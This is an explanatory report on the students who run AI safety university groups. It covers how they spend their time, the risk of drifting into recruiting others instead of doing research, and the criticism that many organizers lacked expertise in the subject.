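# Generalists as organizers in AI safety community building, and how much subject expertise the role requires

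## Organizers, generalists and object-level work

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including the loss of human control over AI systems or human extinction. Since about 2021, students in North America and Europe have run university clubs that teach the subject to other students and try to bring some of them into careers in the field. Around 2022, people in the field began to argue about the students running these clubs. Many of these organizers could have tried for research or policy jobs themselves. Critics doubted that running a club was the best use of their time, and that they knew enough about the subject to do it well.

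### The terms

The argument depends on the distinction between object-level work and meta work. Object-level work is work on the problem itself, such as technical safety research, engineering, policy analysis or a job in a government office that deals with AI. Meta work aims to increase or improve the object-level work that other people do, through recruiting, training, events or grants. Field-building is meta work for AI safety. It consists of finding and training people and creating the institutions they need.

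The case for meta work is that an organizer can add more research by recruiting others than by doing it herself. Suppose a student brings two classmates into safety research. Both are about as able as she is, and neither would have found the field without her. She has added about twice the research she could have done alone. This result depends heavily on those conditions. If one classmate would have found the field anyway and the other drops out after a year, she would have added more by doing research herself.

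Activities are easier to classify as object-level or meta work than people or clubs are. In March 2023 The Harvard Crimson described the projects of the student group at Harvard, which included technical research on new methods for detecting anomalous behaviour by AI systems and a search for the components inside a system that produce particular behaviours. The group also ran a reading course for beginners, which is meta work.

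An organizer runs a local group, usually at a university, with or without pay. From here on, "field-builder" means someone whom an organization employs to do field-building, such as the manager of a research fellowship or a staff member who advises thirty student groups. Student organizers of the period often called themselves field-builders too, so the distinction is a little sharper here than in their own writing.

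People use "generalist" in two senses. It can mean a student who has not specialized, such as a second-year who has taken some programming and some economics and could still become an engineer or a policy analyst. It can also mean a person whose strength is managing projects, people or organizations. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, a post about a three-month residency in Berkeley in 2026, uses the word in the second sense. Some residents were organizing workshops for professionals who wanted to enter the field. Others were supporting university groups, building a talent directory for several organizations to share, or serving as chiefs of staff at new organizations.

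"Generalist" can mean someone who has not specialized or someone who is good at getting things done. One does not imply the other, since an unspecialized student may be hopeless at logistics and a good chief of staff may have settled on her career twenty years ago. Student organizers can fit both senses, because they often have not specialized yet and they learn to run things by running a club. A writer who says that "generalists" led the groups may therefore be criticizing their lack of subject knowledge or praising their ability to get things done, and it helps to check which each time.

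### An organizer's week

Most groups' main activity is an introductory reading course, which organizers call a fellowship. The usual template is AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Four to six students meet a facilitator for an hour and a half each week, after about two and a half hours of reading at home. Groups adapt the format freely. Organizers at Harvard and MIT wrote at the end of 2022, in *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, that they lengthened the meetings to two hours and had everyone read in the room. They thought this helped students understand the readings much better and improved the discussions.

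Alongside the course, an organizer holds one-to-one conversations, usually about half an hour long, with members who want to go further. They discuss which classes to take, which summer programmes to apply for and whom to meet. There are also talks, dinners, weekend retreats and afternoons when members work side by side on their own projects.

Someone also has to recruit participants. At Harvard and MIT, organizers advertised through the mailing lists of advanced mathematics and computer science classes and asked members to message their friends. They presented AI safety more as an interesting technical problem than as a way to do good. At Stanford, organizers offered free bubble tea to anyone who came to a half-hour introduction, according to the Anchorage Daily News article *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023).

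How much time does all this take? Gabriel Mukobi, in *The Tree of Life*, his plan from the summer of 2022 for a new group at Stanford, made what he called a very rough calculation for one organizer:

| Activity | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Two reading groups of eight students each | 4 |
| Five one-to-one conversations of 30 minutes | 2.5 |
| One event | 3.5 |
| Total | 10 |

On these figures, one organizer supports 16 students in the reading course and 5 more advanced members, and four organizers support 64 and 20. This is a planning estimate from before the group's first full year, when no one had measured an actual week. It leaves out publicity and other preparation, most of which Mukobi expected to happen before term started. It also leaves out the organizer's own reading or research, perhaps because he took that time for granted. This omission matters for a dispute about how much organizers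 know.

Organizers at Harvard and MIT worked on a larger scale. Over three months in autumn 2022, they went from one weekly paper-reading group of about 15 students to two organizations with an office, two retreats and 13 sections of the introductory course. More than 230 people applied for the course, about 130 enrolled, and about 60 were still attending when the organizers wrote their report. This took more than a dozen organizers, each working over ten hours a week and several nearly full time.

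The Harvard and MIT organizers also divided the labour, whereas Mukobi's calculation assumes that the organizer leads the reading groups herself. The organizers report that all but one of their reading-group facilitators had done research on their group's topic, and that most were doctoral students. An organizer can therefore handle the logistics and leave explaining the papers to others, provided that the university has enough people who can do it.

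### From effective altruism clubs to AI safety groups

Many of these groups grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, and then do it. The movement began with a strong interest in global poverty, but over the years AI rose toward the top of its list of problems. By the middle of 2022 the movement had more than 80 university groups. In January 2021 Richard Ngo, a researcher who later worked at the AI company OpenAI, put together the first version of the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum, and the effective altruism group in Cambridge, England, ran the course online for students elsewhere.

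According to Mukobi, Stanford's effective altruism group turned toward AI during the 2021–22 academic year. It invited more AI researchers to its Monday dinners, held retreats on AI and ran the reading course in the spring. Students the organizers had never met came to the dinners because an email had mentioned an AI speaker. Some of them had heard of the group's introductory course on effective altruism and decided not to apply. Some existing members complained that the group now seemed to be only about AI. Others had become convinced that AI was the most pressing problem but felt they had neither the skills nor the opportunities to do anything about it, since research jobs were scarce.

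In the spring of 2022 the organizers split off a new group, Stanford AI Alignment. "Alignment" is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, though the group also used the word to cover policy work. The split was meant to let the older group go back to comparing causes and the new one approach students who were put off by effective altruism.

Students at other universities started groups at about the same time. Oxford students started a group for technical AI safety in January 2022 and launched it as part of an AI society, outside the effective altruism club. The Harvard Crimson dates the Harvard AI Safety Team to the spring of 2022. Its founder, Alexander Davies, told the newspaper he started it after his machine learning research led him to arguments about the risks of powerful AI.

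The effective altruism group at Georgia Tech, which had started only in August 2021, ran the reading course itself instead of setting up a separate organization. The course ran from February to April 2022 and had 33 participants. About 30 of them had no earlier contact with the group, which suggests that the subject attracted them more than effective altruism did.

Nobody kept a proper register of groups. An informal list from mid-2022 had 16 with substantial AI safety activity, and by November the estimate was about 30. Anchorage Daily News reported in July 2023 that AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in the previous year and a half, and that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable foundation, was financing many of the students who led them. The counts differ, probably because the informal list included effective altruism clubs that also taught AI safety. By either count, a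 handful of experiments became a recognizable kind of student society within about two years. The groups also kept changing, and by June 2023 Mukobi had added a note to his plan that Stanford's group had diverged significantly from parts of it.

### The meta trap

The effective altruists who started these groups already had a name for one way they could go wrong, the "meta trap". Peter Wildeford (2015), writing as Peter Hurford, described it in *EA risks falling into a "meta trap". But we can avoid it*. In his example, a donor pays someone to find advisers for new university chapters. This makes sense if the chapters bring in students who go on to do something useful. But if the chapters tell their recruits that building chapters is the best thing they could do, the recruits will build chapters, whose recruits will do the same. Wildeford compared the result to an imaginary "Club Club", whose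 meetings deal only with how to advertise the club and keep its members. He did not think effective altruism had reached that point in 2015, and he was writing about the movement in general, well before AI safety groups were common. The same worry applies to those groups. Mukobi listed field-building among the careers his group would prepare members for, alongside research, engineering and governance, and his main measure of success was the number of students the group steered into valuable careers. Unless somebody checks which careers those are, the measure counts a recruit who becomes a recruiter the same as one who becomes a researcher.

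### Three grades of object-level expertise

Critics who say that an organizer does not know enough about AI safety may mean different kinds of knowledge. This report divides object-level expertise, which is knowledge of the problem itself, into three grades of its own: context, fluency and practice. People in the field do not use these grades as a scale.

Context is knowing what the field is trying to do, who does it and what it lacks. On the technical side, an organizer with context knows that interpretability researchers try to work out how neural networks work internally, and she can name a few teams doing this, though she might not be able to follow one of their papers. She also knows that newcomers tend to outnumber the mentors who could supervise them. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* predicted this shortage for the two groups' members. On the policy side, she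 knows which government bodies and think tanks work on AI, roughly which rules they are debating, and where a law student could apply for a summer position.

People in the field use the word "context" in much this sense. *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring*, a post from July 2026, describes a short introductory call that screens prospective group founders for "AI safety context", commitment to the mission, initiative and free time. The call requires no preparation, so it is unlikely to test for more than general familiarity with the field.

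An organizer is fluent when she can follow current work, explain it, and answer objections from a newcomer who is well informed about a related field. For example, the Harvard AI Safety Team's introductory technical course covers goal misgeneralization, which happens when an AI system learns a goal that matched the intended one during training, then pursues the learned goal in situations where the two goals call for different behavior. A machine learning student may object that this is only the familiar failure of models on unfamiliar data. A fluent organizer can reply that, unlike in the familiar failure, the system still acts competently but pursues the wrong goal.

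One policy example is an argument that Max Nadeau, then the deputy director of the Harvard group, made to The Harvard Crimson. He said that economic or military competition may push organizations to deploy dangerous models early to stay ahead. An economics student may answer that companies already have good reason to avoid disasters, which are bad for business. An organizer fluent in the subject could reply that a company bears only part of the harm from a very large accident but most of the loss from coming second. The organizer would also admit that this reply is weaker for small accidents, where the victims can sue and the company can afford to pay.

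Practice means having done research, engineering or policy work that others in the field have judged. Even long private study does not count, because nobody else has had the chance to correct it. A policy analyst has practice if, for example, she has drafted a proposal on how AI developers should report accidents and has had officials or other analysts criticize it in detail. Practice is also specific to an area. Someone who publishes on interpretability may have only context in policy, and a doctoral student with a strong record in another part of machine learning may lack even context in AI safety.

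Davies, the founder of the Harvard group, is an example of an organizer with technical experience. His profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme, *Xander Davies*, describes him as the leader of the red-teaming group at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Red-teaming here means attacking the safeguards on advanced AI models to find and fix their weak points. Davies was already doing machine learning research when he founded the Harvard group, so he had at least a little technical experience as an organizer, though his present job is poor evidence of how much he knew about AI safety in the spring of 2022.

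## Why capable students became organizers

In a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emma Williamson (emma-w1), a Stanford student who had a full-time community-building grant for one summer, described how students can become organizers without deciding to. She wrote that students who spend their time running a group do not test whether they would be good at anything else, so they lack other skills and running groups becomes their default career. She was writing about effective altruism clubs, but many AI safety groups grew out of those clubs and copied their methods.

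Students drift into organizing when they take the role because it is available, without having compared it with object-level work. One critic of effective altruism gave the example of a young economics student whose subject could be very useful to the movement in ten years, but who ends up building the community because she wants to contribute now.

### Drift, considered choice and comparative advantage

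An organizer has made a considered choice if she compared organizing with at least one realistic alternative, such as AI safety research or policy work, and preferred organizing. She might have made that comparison through a summer research project, a policy internship, or a few serious conversations with people who do the work. Someone who applied for research jobs, got none and then took over a student group did not drift into organizing either, since she had found out what she could get. A shortage of research jobs will therefore produce disappointed applicants as well as people who drifted into organizing, and we cannot infer from a shortage which of them were running the groups.

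Comparative advantage concerns who should do which job, however they came to be doing it. Suppose two students could contribute the following amounts, in invented units:

| | Research | Organizing |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 8 |
| Ben | 2 | 6 |

Ana is better than Ben at both research and organizing. They contribute 16 in total if she does research and he organizes, compared with 10 if they swap. Ben has the comparative advantage in organizing because he gives up so little research to do it. Being an excellent organizer is therefore not enough reason for Ana to organize.

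Comparing jobs doesn't guarantee a good choice, but students who never do it will end up in the right job only by luck. *Organise an effective altruism local group*, a page by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, says organizing will be the best option for some people if they fit the role especially well. The charity based this on what it calls a shallow investigation and admits that it may be biased because it is part of the effective altruism movement.

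### Few research placements

In early 2022, a critic of university AI safety groups pointed to a shortage of research jobs. Anthropic, an AI company, and Redwood Research, a non-profit safety laboratory, had recently had about 100 applicants for each technical research position. The critic expected fewer than 1% of a group's members to get jobs in AI safety, and doubted that anyone could sustain a community around a cause with so few openings. The critic thought organizers would do better to leave their groups and recruit people specifically for those jobs.

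The 1% figure is a guess and does not follow from the 100-to-1 ratio. People apply to several employers, so the same person may be counted at both Anthropic and Redwood. The ratio also leaves out policy jobs and includes many applicants who never belonged to a student group.

The critic thought most of the applicants were badly underqualified and that the two employers would have hired more people if the applicants had been better. An organizer at Georgia Tech blamed the job advertisements, which set hardly any firm requirements and asked for things like broad knowledge and enthusiasm. The organizer wrote that a fairer question was how much harder these jobs were to get than other good jobs in AI, since those are also hard to get and ordinary AI clubs still survive. Another commenter defended the loose advertisements because strict cutoffs can put off talented people, and could immediately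 think of three leaders in the field who had never started or never finished an undergraduate degree. The same commenter pointed to a clear standard for engineers from Andy Jones of Anthropic, which was whether they could write a substantial change to a major machine learning library.

The Georgia Tech organizer was right at least about Georgia Tech. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, by Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative, describes an active group in 2024–25. But a club can flourish without getting many members into jobs, so we can't infer from the group's activity how scarce the jobs were.

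Most second-year students could not have met Jones's standard. They had to choose between running the club and learning enough to meet it, so the shortage that mattered to them was of internships and supervision. Evidence of this shortage is mixed. Agarwalla (2022), in *What comes after the intro fellowship?*, wrote that students wanted more internships and projects connected with effective altruism than the movement could offer, but she also thought it had not yet run out of mentors. Supervised research has remained competitive since then. Kairos (2026), which supports AI safety student groups and runs the research training programme SPAR, reported 6,000 applications for a round with well over 500 places.

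There is better evidence that keen students had little to do during term. Agarwalla invented a second-year student, Aria, who enjoys the introductory course and wants to help in her spare time, but finds little she can easily do. One reader of *What comes after the intro fellowship?* agreed that groups needed to fill the gap between the course and graduation, including for students who did not want to become organizers. A 2020 survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organization, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports local groups, covered 222 such groups. About half the organizers gave their group 1 or 2 out of 5 for catering to people who wanted to make a difference in their spare time.

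The problem was older than the AI safety groups. In 2019 *Can the EA community copy Teach for America?* proposed looking for "Task Y", something useful that people could do without building their whole career around effective altruism. Ideally it would stay effective however many people did it, and they would be able to see the good they were doing. Running a student group meets some of this description. It fits around a degree, and organizers are encouraged when they see a full room. But one campus needs only a few organizers, so the role can't absorb everyone who wants to help. Commenters suggested translating articles, editing papers and helping at conferences, so Aria would have had other options, but none of them came with a title and a team.

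### The bar for becoming an organizer

Becoming an organizer was much easier than becoming a researcher. *Community building can be a great early career move*, by a paid organizer at Oxford, lists self-motivation, getting on with people, being organized and communicating well as qualities that help, though candidates did not need all of them. The list does not include a record of research or policy work, but it does include being able to explain complex ideas.

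People also did not need to have organized before. In the 2020 survey, nearly all organizers said they understood the principles of effective altruism, but about a fifth said they lacked understanding or experience of community building.

*Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes how Lucy and Josh started theirs at the University of British Columbia. In May 2024 they attended a three-day workshop in California, where people who already ran AI safety groups showed them that starting one was achievable and worthwhile. Their university had a strong computer science programme but no visible AI safety community, which was a decent reason to start a group. Their experience also shows how soon after meeting organizers someone could become one, whereas a student who wanted to do research usually had to find a supervisor first.

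Organizing can be easy to start but hard to do well. One commenter on *EA group organizer career paths outside of EA* compared running a large group full-time to founding a start-up or a charity. The commenter thought that people should try it only if they had plenty of other options both before starting and after leaving, and that most organizers should treat their group as a side project. People who followed this advice would be unlikely to drift into full-time organizing, because they would have to turn down other options to do it.

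### Pay, status and counting members

Organizing could also pay well. According to the Oxford organizer, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded many of these students, offered organizers who were not undergraduates between $60,000 and $95,000 a year, or £35,800 to £55,900 in Britain. That was comparable to pay in competitive graduate jobs such as consulting. Organizers had to work at least ten hours a week to qualify for funding.

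Some students found the money embarrassing. The founder of an effective altruism group at the University of Illinois wrote in *Big EA and its infinite money printer* that one of the main activities was assuring people there was nothing suspicious about how much the group received from the movement's central funders.

Money cannot explain most organizing, however, since the 2020 survey found that most organizers were unpaid, and plenty of students run societies for nothing. Pay probably mattered more at graduation, when students could apply for a salary to keep running their old group but might have to study for months at their own expense to become safety researchers. The terms have since changed. In 2025 Kairos took over the financing of AI safety organizers from Open Philanthropy. *Start an AI safety group with the Pathfinder Fellowship* describes its current offer, which covers group expenses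 and lets graduate students apply for a stipend.

Organizers may also have gotten credit for making their groups grow. One commenter on Williamson's post said that people in effective altruism admired fast-growing groups and asked how to copy them. The commenter suspected, but was not sure, that funders judged grant renewals partly by how many "highly engaged" members a group had produced. If so, organizers would have benefited from recruiting people who would recruit others.

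Such a count could have the same flaw as Mukobi's measure of success for the Stanford group. In the 2020 survey, for example, volunteering six hours a week on related projects counted toward the second-highest level of engagement, whether a member spent them running the club or learning to do research. No funder is on record as using these survey categories to award grants.

At least one organization has counted new organizers as a success. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) set a target for 2025–26 that at least seven of its ten pilot universities should have a succession plan with incoming organizers already identified. Every student society needs successors, because without them it disappears when its founders graduate. But a club that encourages half its members to organize, instead of training one replacement for each departing organizer, has started to fall into the meta trap.

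The survey suggests that status was a weak motive. Many organizers said that internships, mentoring or chances to meet people at effective altruism organizations would make them keener to run their groups, but far fewer said the same of recognition and appreciation. The real difference is probably smaller, because people may not like to admit to wanting recognition.

### Copying the person who recruited you

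Williamson argued that the people a group attracts often start by recruiting others, because their own recruiters were doing the same. A commenter made a related argument by comparing two hypothetical groups whose websites were identical except for the members' profiles. The first group's profiles showed students with internships at organizations working on large-scale risks, published research and serious writing, while the second group's showed almost none of this. The commenter was fairly confident that the first group would attract suitable people, and suspected that the second would get worse with each year's intake.

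Another commenter said that people who worked directly on hard problems had motivated them much more than people who only talked about how important the problems were.

All this is plausible but untested. To test it, someone would have to compare what happened to students whose first contact was a researcher with what happened to those whose first contact was a full-time organizer. Even then, the results might mislead, because students who already liked research would be more likely to seek out researchers. The British Columbia group's story is consistent with imitation, but its founders might well have started something anyway.

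### How organizing used up the time for research

Williamson estimated that more than 60% of university organizers spent over 70 to 80% of their effective altruism time on what she called marketing. She defined this very broadly, to include advertising, pitching, running introductory courses, booking venues, holding one-to-one conversations aimed at recruitment, and explaining to others how to do all this. She counted everything that built up an organizer's own knowledge or career as learning.

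She said the estimate came from informal conversations with other organizers, who spent about five minutes on a rough calculation. One of them put the share at around 90%. She asked for someone to do a proper survey.

An organizer who does ten hours of marketing a week would divide her time as follows:

| Marketing as a share of the total | Hours of marketing | Hours left for learning |
|---|---|---|
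| 80% | 10 | 2.5 |
| 70% | 10 | 4.3 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 |

Williamson wanted most organizers to spend less than half their time on marketing. As the last row shows, an organizer who kept up her ten hours of marketing would need at least ten more for learning, for a total of at least twenty hours a week on top of a degree. Few students could manage that. A student with 12.5 hours to spare would have to cut her marketing to about six, and a good part of the club's programme would then go to someone else or stop.

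The result also depends on what counts as marketing. Mukobi's ten-hour week for an organizer included four hours of leading reading groups. If the organizer also spends 2.5 hours on private study, marketing takes up 80% of the total on Williamson's definition. If the reading groups count as learning instead, it takes up 48%, which is within her limit. One reason to count them as learning is that the Oxford organizer found that leading the introductory course several times deepened their understanding of the basic ideas. But an organizer leading the same beginners' readings for the fifth time is probably learning more about teaching than about AI.

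The median organizer in the 2020 survey spent ten hours a month on organizing, not ten hours a week. The survey may understate how much time the most ambitious student groups required in 2022, because it included city and national groups and the pandemic had disrupted everyone's activities that year. Still, someone who organizes for ten hours a month has plenty of time to try research. Lost time is a much better explanation for what happened at the largest groups, such as those at Harvard and MIT, where a few organizers worked nearly full-time.

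One commenter, who had founded the effective altruism group at Yale, objected that Williamson had left out what organizers learn from their degrees. The commenter had spent much more time on classes in writing, negotiation and the programming language R than on the group, and had learned useful skills in them. This answers the charge that organizers learned nothing. It is a weaker answer to the charge that they never tried safety research, because very few universities taught it in 2022.

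Williamson thought the most promising members were usually the ones who got most involved, and that about 70% of them became organizers. If so, the groups were using their best people inefficiently, because those students could often do more good by learning, many of the people they approached had no interest, and those who were interested often started recruiting too. She estimated that about half of group members did too much marketing. Her figures do not support that, because 60% of 70% is 42%, and it applies only to the most promising members.

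Her remedy was for organizers to do whatever would most help their own development and invite others to join. Someone who needed to understand a research report could run a reading group on it, and so learn and organize in the same hours. A commenter pointed out that beginners might come to a discussion of a specialist report, understand very little and never return. Later, *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* advised groups to protect the time of members who are already doing important research.

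### The case for organizing

Many who replied to Williamson thought organizing was often a good use of a capable student's time. A new group with no committed members cannot do advanced research, and if its most enthusiastic member does not recruit anyone, probably nobody will. One commenter had avoided organizing at university because learning seemed a better use of time, and regretted it.

Supporters relied mainly on the multiplier argument, that one organizer can bring several people into valuable work. In a 2021 calculation, the Centre for Effective Altruism's university team assumed that each highly engaged graduate of its programme would create an extra $2 million of value a year for 40 years. At the team's 20% discount rate, this has a present value of about $10 million. These figures would make almost any amount of organizing worthwhile, but that conclusion depends on the assumed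 $2 million. One student organizer made a more modest version of the argument. People who seemed likely to do good work had said they would never have become involved without this organizer, who was unsure that spending more time learning would have had as large an effect.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, made the most developed case. He thought that students who did outreach well often had more impact through it than in their later jobs, and that someone working 15 hours a week would achieve more than three times as much as someone working five. He therefore proposed that two or three people in each university group focus mainly on outreach, perhaps with a recent graduate doing it full-time, while everyone else prepared for careers working on the problems themselves.

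Three students with 15 hours a week each could divide 15 hours of outreach and 30 hours of study in at least two ways. One could do all the outreach while the other two study, or each could do five hours of outreach and ten of study. If Todd is right about the hours, specializing produces more outreach for the same amount of study, but it also produces one organizer who has not studied at all.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in Oxford, accepted much of this but disliked the proposal. He agreed that 15 hours would achieve more than three times as much as five, though not vastly more, and he thought a less specialized arrangement would usually be worth the difference. He thought professionals who had spent years learning what the field needed could do the mass outreach. Students would be more persuasive in small conversations if they were seriously engaged in something besides outreach,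 because they could talk sincerely about their own experience. He also wanted many people to learn a little about outreach at university, because he thought professionals in direct work should make some time for community building.

Todd conceded that if full-time professionals really would cover mass outreach and overall coordination, it was plausible that students should by default concentrate on learning and career planning. But he remembered that many of the organizers who had brought in the most people had made their group their main focus outside their studies and had done little direct work. He added that they were also exceptional in other ways and had had easier opportunities. Cotton-Barratt had the impression that some of the very successful organizers had also been rather obsessive about understanding the problems. He asked whether anyone had seriously tried spending 60% of their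 time on learning and 40% on outreach and found that the outreach suffered, but nobody in the exchange gave an example.

By the end, their disagreement was fairly narrow. Both sides thought outreach was worthwhile, but they differed over whether students were the right people to do it as their main activity. That depended on how many professionals there would be, and most universities in 2022 had none.

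Organizers also pointed to the skills they gained. The Oxford organizer listed running retreats, public speaking, and managing volunteers and several projects at once, and added that organizers get to know many potential employers. Former organizers had gone into operations, policy and research. A commenter on the discussion of career paths thought even a future researcher might gain as much from learning to explain complex ideas, or to think clearly in a group, as from learning another programming language. But the commenter was recommending organizing as a side project.

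People learned less reliably from full-time organizing. Someone who had organized full-time in Germany for a year and a half had learned a lot but would have learned faster with a partner, more training or more mentoring. The Oxford organizer conceded that the job was unlikely to suit people who needed evidence of specific technical skills, and knew several organizers who had burned out or left early. A reader who had done research and run a recruitment organization, but never a university group, suspected that most people would learn more in a specialized job at an established organization.

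So a student who wanted to manage people or projects could reasonably have become an organizer for her own development. The case is much weaker for someone who wanted to do technical research and was organizing full-time because that was the job she could get. Another commenter noted that the movement's interests may differ from the individual's. Recruiting five excellent people might be the most valuable thing an organizer ever does, but the skills she gains may give her fewer career options than real expertise would.

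### What organizers said about themselves

In most of the published accounts, organizers do not say that they wanted to do research, could not find a position and ran a group instead, as we would expect if scarce placements had produced them. The Oxford organizer thought the job had been a good move but worried that this might be a justification after the fact. *Building a campus EA group in no time* is by a graduate student at Princeton who also works part-time at Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. This student believes that an hour spent on the group has done about as much good as an hour spent on grantmaking, and so made a considered choice to organize despite already having another way to contribute.

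*AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* is by an organizer who ran groups at Stanford and then helped build AI safety groups at MIT and Harvard. It compares AI safety field building with effective altruism community building and concludes that AI safety groups were generally more valuable. The author had clearly thought about which role to take, but the comparison was between two kinds of organizing. A student can choose carefully between those without ever asking whether she should be doing research.

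Lucy and Josh advise organizers to be ruthless about priorities, which may mean putting their own career development ahead of the group. A commenter on Williamson's post had organized a biosecurity group that fizzled out because its core members had learned enough to concentrate on direct work. The commenter thought this was "not a bad outcome". Stanford's effective altruism group lists a former member who went on to research AI policy at GovAI and the RAND Corporation, and another who founded several field-building projects and now works on strengthening democracy.

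These accounts show that not everyone who tried organizing got stuck in it, but they don't show how common drift was. People who write publicly about running a group tend to be those who enjoyed it, and groups use their websites to promote their successes. Drift is also hard to notice in oneself, and a person who never looked at the alternatives has little reason to mention them.

No published survey appears to have asked organizers what else they had applied for and what they planned to do next. The Local Career Advice Network, a volunteer project, surveyed 27 organizers in February 2020 but asked what was holding back their members' careers. The report on the 2020 groups survey gives no figures on organizers' own career plans, but it does show that internships, mentoring and professional contacts would make many organizers keener to run their groups. That could mean they were still hoping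 for a different job, but half of them were 25 or younger, and most people that age would welcome an internship.

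## The criticism that groups were led by people with little depth

An organizer who spends ten hours a week running a club and two or three hours reading is unlikely to become fluent in AI safety. Critics thought this harmed the group as well as the organizer. They made the argument in pieces, which fit together like this:

1. Many organizers had context, but neither fluency nor practice.
2. Newcomers judge the field by the organizers they meet.
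3. Able technical and policy students leave when organizers cannot answer their objections, while people who like outreach stay.
4. The members who stay adopt the organizers' conclusions instead of forming their own.
5. The group therefore produces more organizers, who know no more than the last ones did.

Any of these claims could be true without the next. A student might notice that the organizer doesn't know the subject well and stay anyway because it interests her. A member might take all her opinions from the organizer and still become an engineer.

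### Which groups the critics were describing

Most of the evidence concerns effective altruism groups, because there were more of them to criticize. *AI safety university groups* acknowledged that universities had seen little in-depth community building on AI safety, and *AI safety university organizing* added that most AI safety groups had not existed for long. Williamson wrote about effective altruism groups, as did Theo Hawking in *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* (2022). *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023) is by a student who had just resigned as president of Columbia University's effective altruism group. The main exception, *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* (2023), is about AI safety groups. "Epistemics" is the movement's word for how well people reason their way to their beliefs.

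Some of the complaints apply less to AI safety groups. One of Hawking's friends liked the ideas of effective altruism but stayed away because she felt she could not half-join, whereas a student can attend an AI safety group's reading course without adopting a philosophy of life. For this reason, a commenter who had organized in Cambridge, England, since 2015 had come to prefer groups built around a single problem. The former Columbia president complained that members talked about comparing the world's problems but rarely did so, a criticism that applies less to AI safety groups because they don't promise to make such comparisons.

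The complaint about unanswered objections applies much better to AI safety groups. They copied the format of the introductory course, so participants also expect the organizer to answer when someone disagrees. Answering may be harder in an AI safety group, because some of the participants will be studying machine learning.

### How much organizers knew

Hawking found it odd that people who had known about effective altruism for less than ten months were running student groups, often with significant resources. *University EA Groups Need Fixing* shows how this could happen. Three months after getting involved, the former president of Columbia's group went to San Francisco for a conference and then a retreat for people who build groups. The other guests discussed ideas he knew nothing about, and he nodded and sometimes said they made sense. He came home believing that AI safety was the most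 important problem, and soon afterwards became president with some context but little fluency.

The best evidence that he was not unusual comes from the Centre for Effective Altruism. The head of its university groups team replied to his post that one of the most common reasons for declining a group was that its organizers agreed with the ideas without understanding the main arguments around them. The team tested applicants' understanding in interviews by raising several counterarguments. If applicants failed, the team told them to read more before starting a group and encouraged them to apply again later.

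Many would-be organizers lacked fluency, but the team interviewed applicants and did not support those who failed. The head of the team acknowledged that some people passed who shouldn't have, and that the team knowingly accepted some students with gaps because it expects students to be learning. She gave no numbers. The interviews were also for effective altruism groups, and an applicant could pass without being able to discuss any technical problem in AI safety.

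*Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* makes the same criticism of AI safety field-building. According to the post, many people do this work because they believe the issue is important, but are not experts in AI safety or machine learning. This is one person's impression, and it doesn't fit every group. The founder of the Harvard group had done machine learning research, and most of the reading-group facilitators at Harvard and MIT were doctoral students. Nobody appears to have tested a sample of organizers, so we can't say how many lack expertise.

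Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at the AI company DeepMind who once ran two effective altruism university groups, tested at least 19 people by asking them to make a case to him for working on AI alignment. They may not have included any organizers. Two of them made a case that Shah did not think was clearly flawed, a result quoted in *A basic argument for AI risk* (Sempere, 2022). Shah guessed that about 50 people in the world could make such a case.

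If the guess is even roughly right, most organizers would fail, but so would many researchers, so failing would be little evidence about organizers in particular. The two successful arguments had modest conclusions. One was that the risk from AI is "non-trivially likely", and the other was only that it is a speculative worry worth investigating. Perhaps some of the other 17 failed because their conclusions were too strong, a mistake an organizer can learn to avoid without doing any research.

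Technical experience does not guarantee fluency in AI safety either. Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen, a data scientist who helped organize effective altruism in Finland, described her experience in *How I failed to form views on AI safety*. For several years she avoided the question, first by saying she didn't know enough about AI risk and later by deciding she wasn't talented enough to work on it. In 2021 she read two of the best-known books on the subject. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made her take the risk less seriously, while Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* persuaded her that people could at least approach the problem sensibly. She then took the AGI Safety Fundamentals course.

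After all this she still had no coherent opinion and did not understand why other people were convinced. She had a master's degree in the field and built language software for a living, so she did not lack technical knowledge. Her example shows that an organizer without a settled view may have thought harder about the subject than one who has accepted the standard arguments.

### What newcomers judge by

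Williamson argued that students rarely get a detailed understanding of effective altruism from their first contact with it. They remember a slogan (for example, that effective altruists only care about AI safety), the advertising, or the people doing the advertising. If those people seem mainly interested in converting others, the group will remind students of a religion. Williamson's evidence was a half-serious example from a student message board.

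A commenter on *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, a data scientist in her thirties with three degrees, wrote that she had kept her distance from the community for about three years, although its ideas had appealed to her since her partner introduced her to them. From the outside, she saw a few influential figures and many idealistic young recruits, including student leaders who seemed to need scripts and strict messaging because nobody quite trusted them. This put her off, as the critics would predict. But she judged the community by more than its organizers, and she eventually signed up for an introductory course, partly because she had met other members through her partner and liked them.

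Other people make up their minds before they meet an organizer. A friend of Hawking's who worked in statistics freely called effective altruism a cult and, as far as Hawking knew, had never been to an event. Mathematicians at Hawking's university often said similar things.

The Cambridge organizer had heard the same at a freshers' fair, where students sign up for clubs. People at a table near the effective altruism stall overheard roughly ten groups of three say they thought the movement was a cult. That was 1% to 1.5% of the 2,000 to 3,000 or so people who passed through. The true share could be higher, since most conversations were out of earshot. However, the organizer had the impression that many of these students knew of effective altruism before they reached the stall. If so, they had arrived with their opinion, and a better-informed person at the stall would not have made much difference.

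Another commenter was reluctant to change anything over a few sarcastic teenagers, and wanted to hear from capable people who shared the movement's goals, had thought about it carefully, and had decided not to take part. The Cambridge organizer replied that these were students at a top science university, and that quieter and more conscientious students would hear the remarks too. Both points seem reasonable. The remarks are evidence of a bad reputation, but they don't show whether organizers knew their subject.

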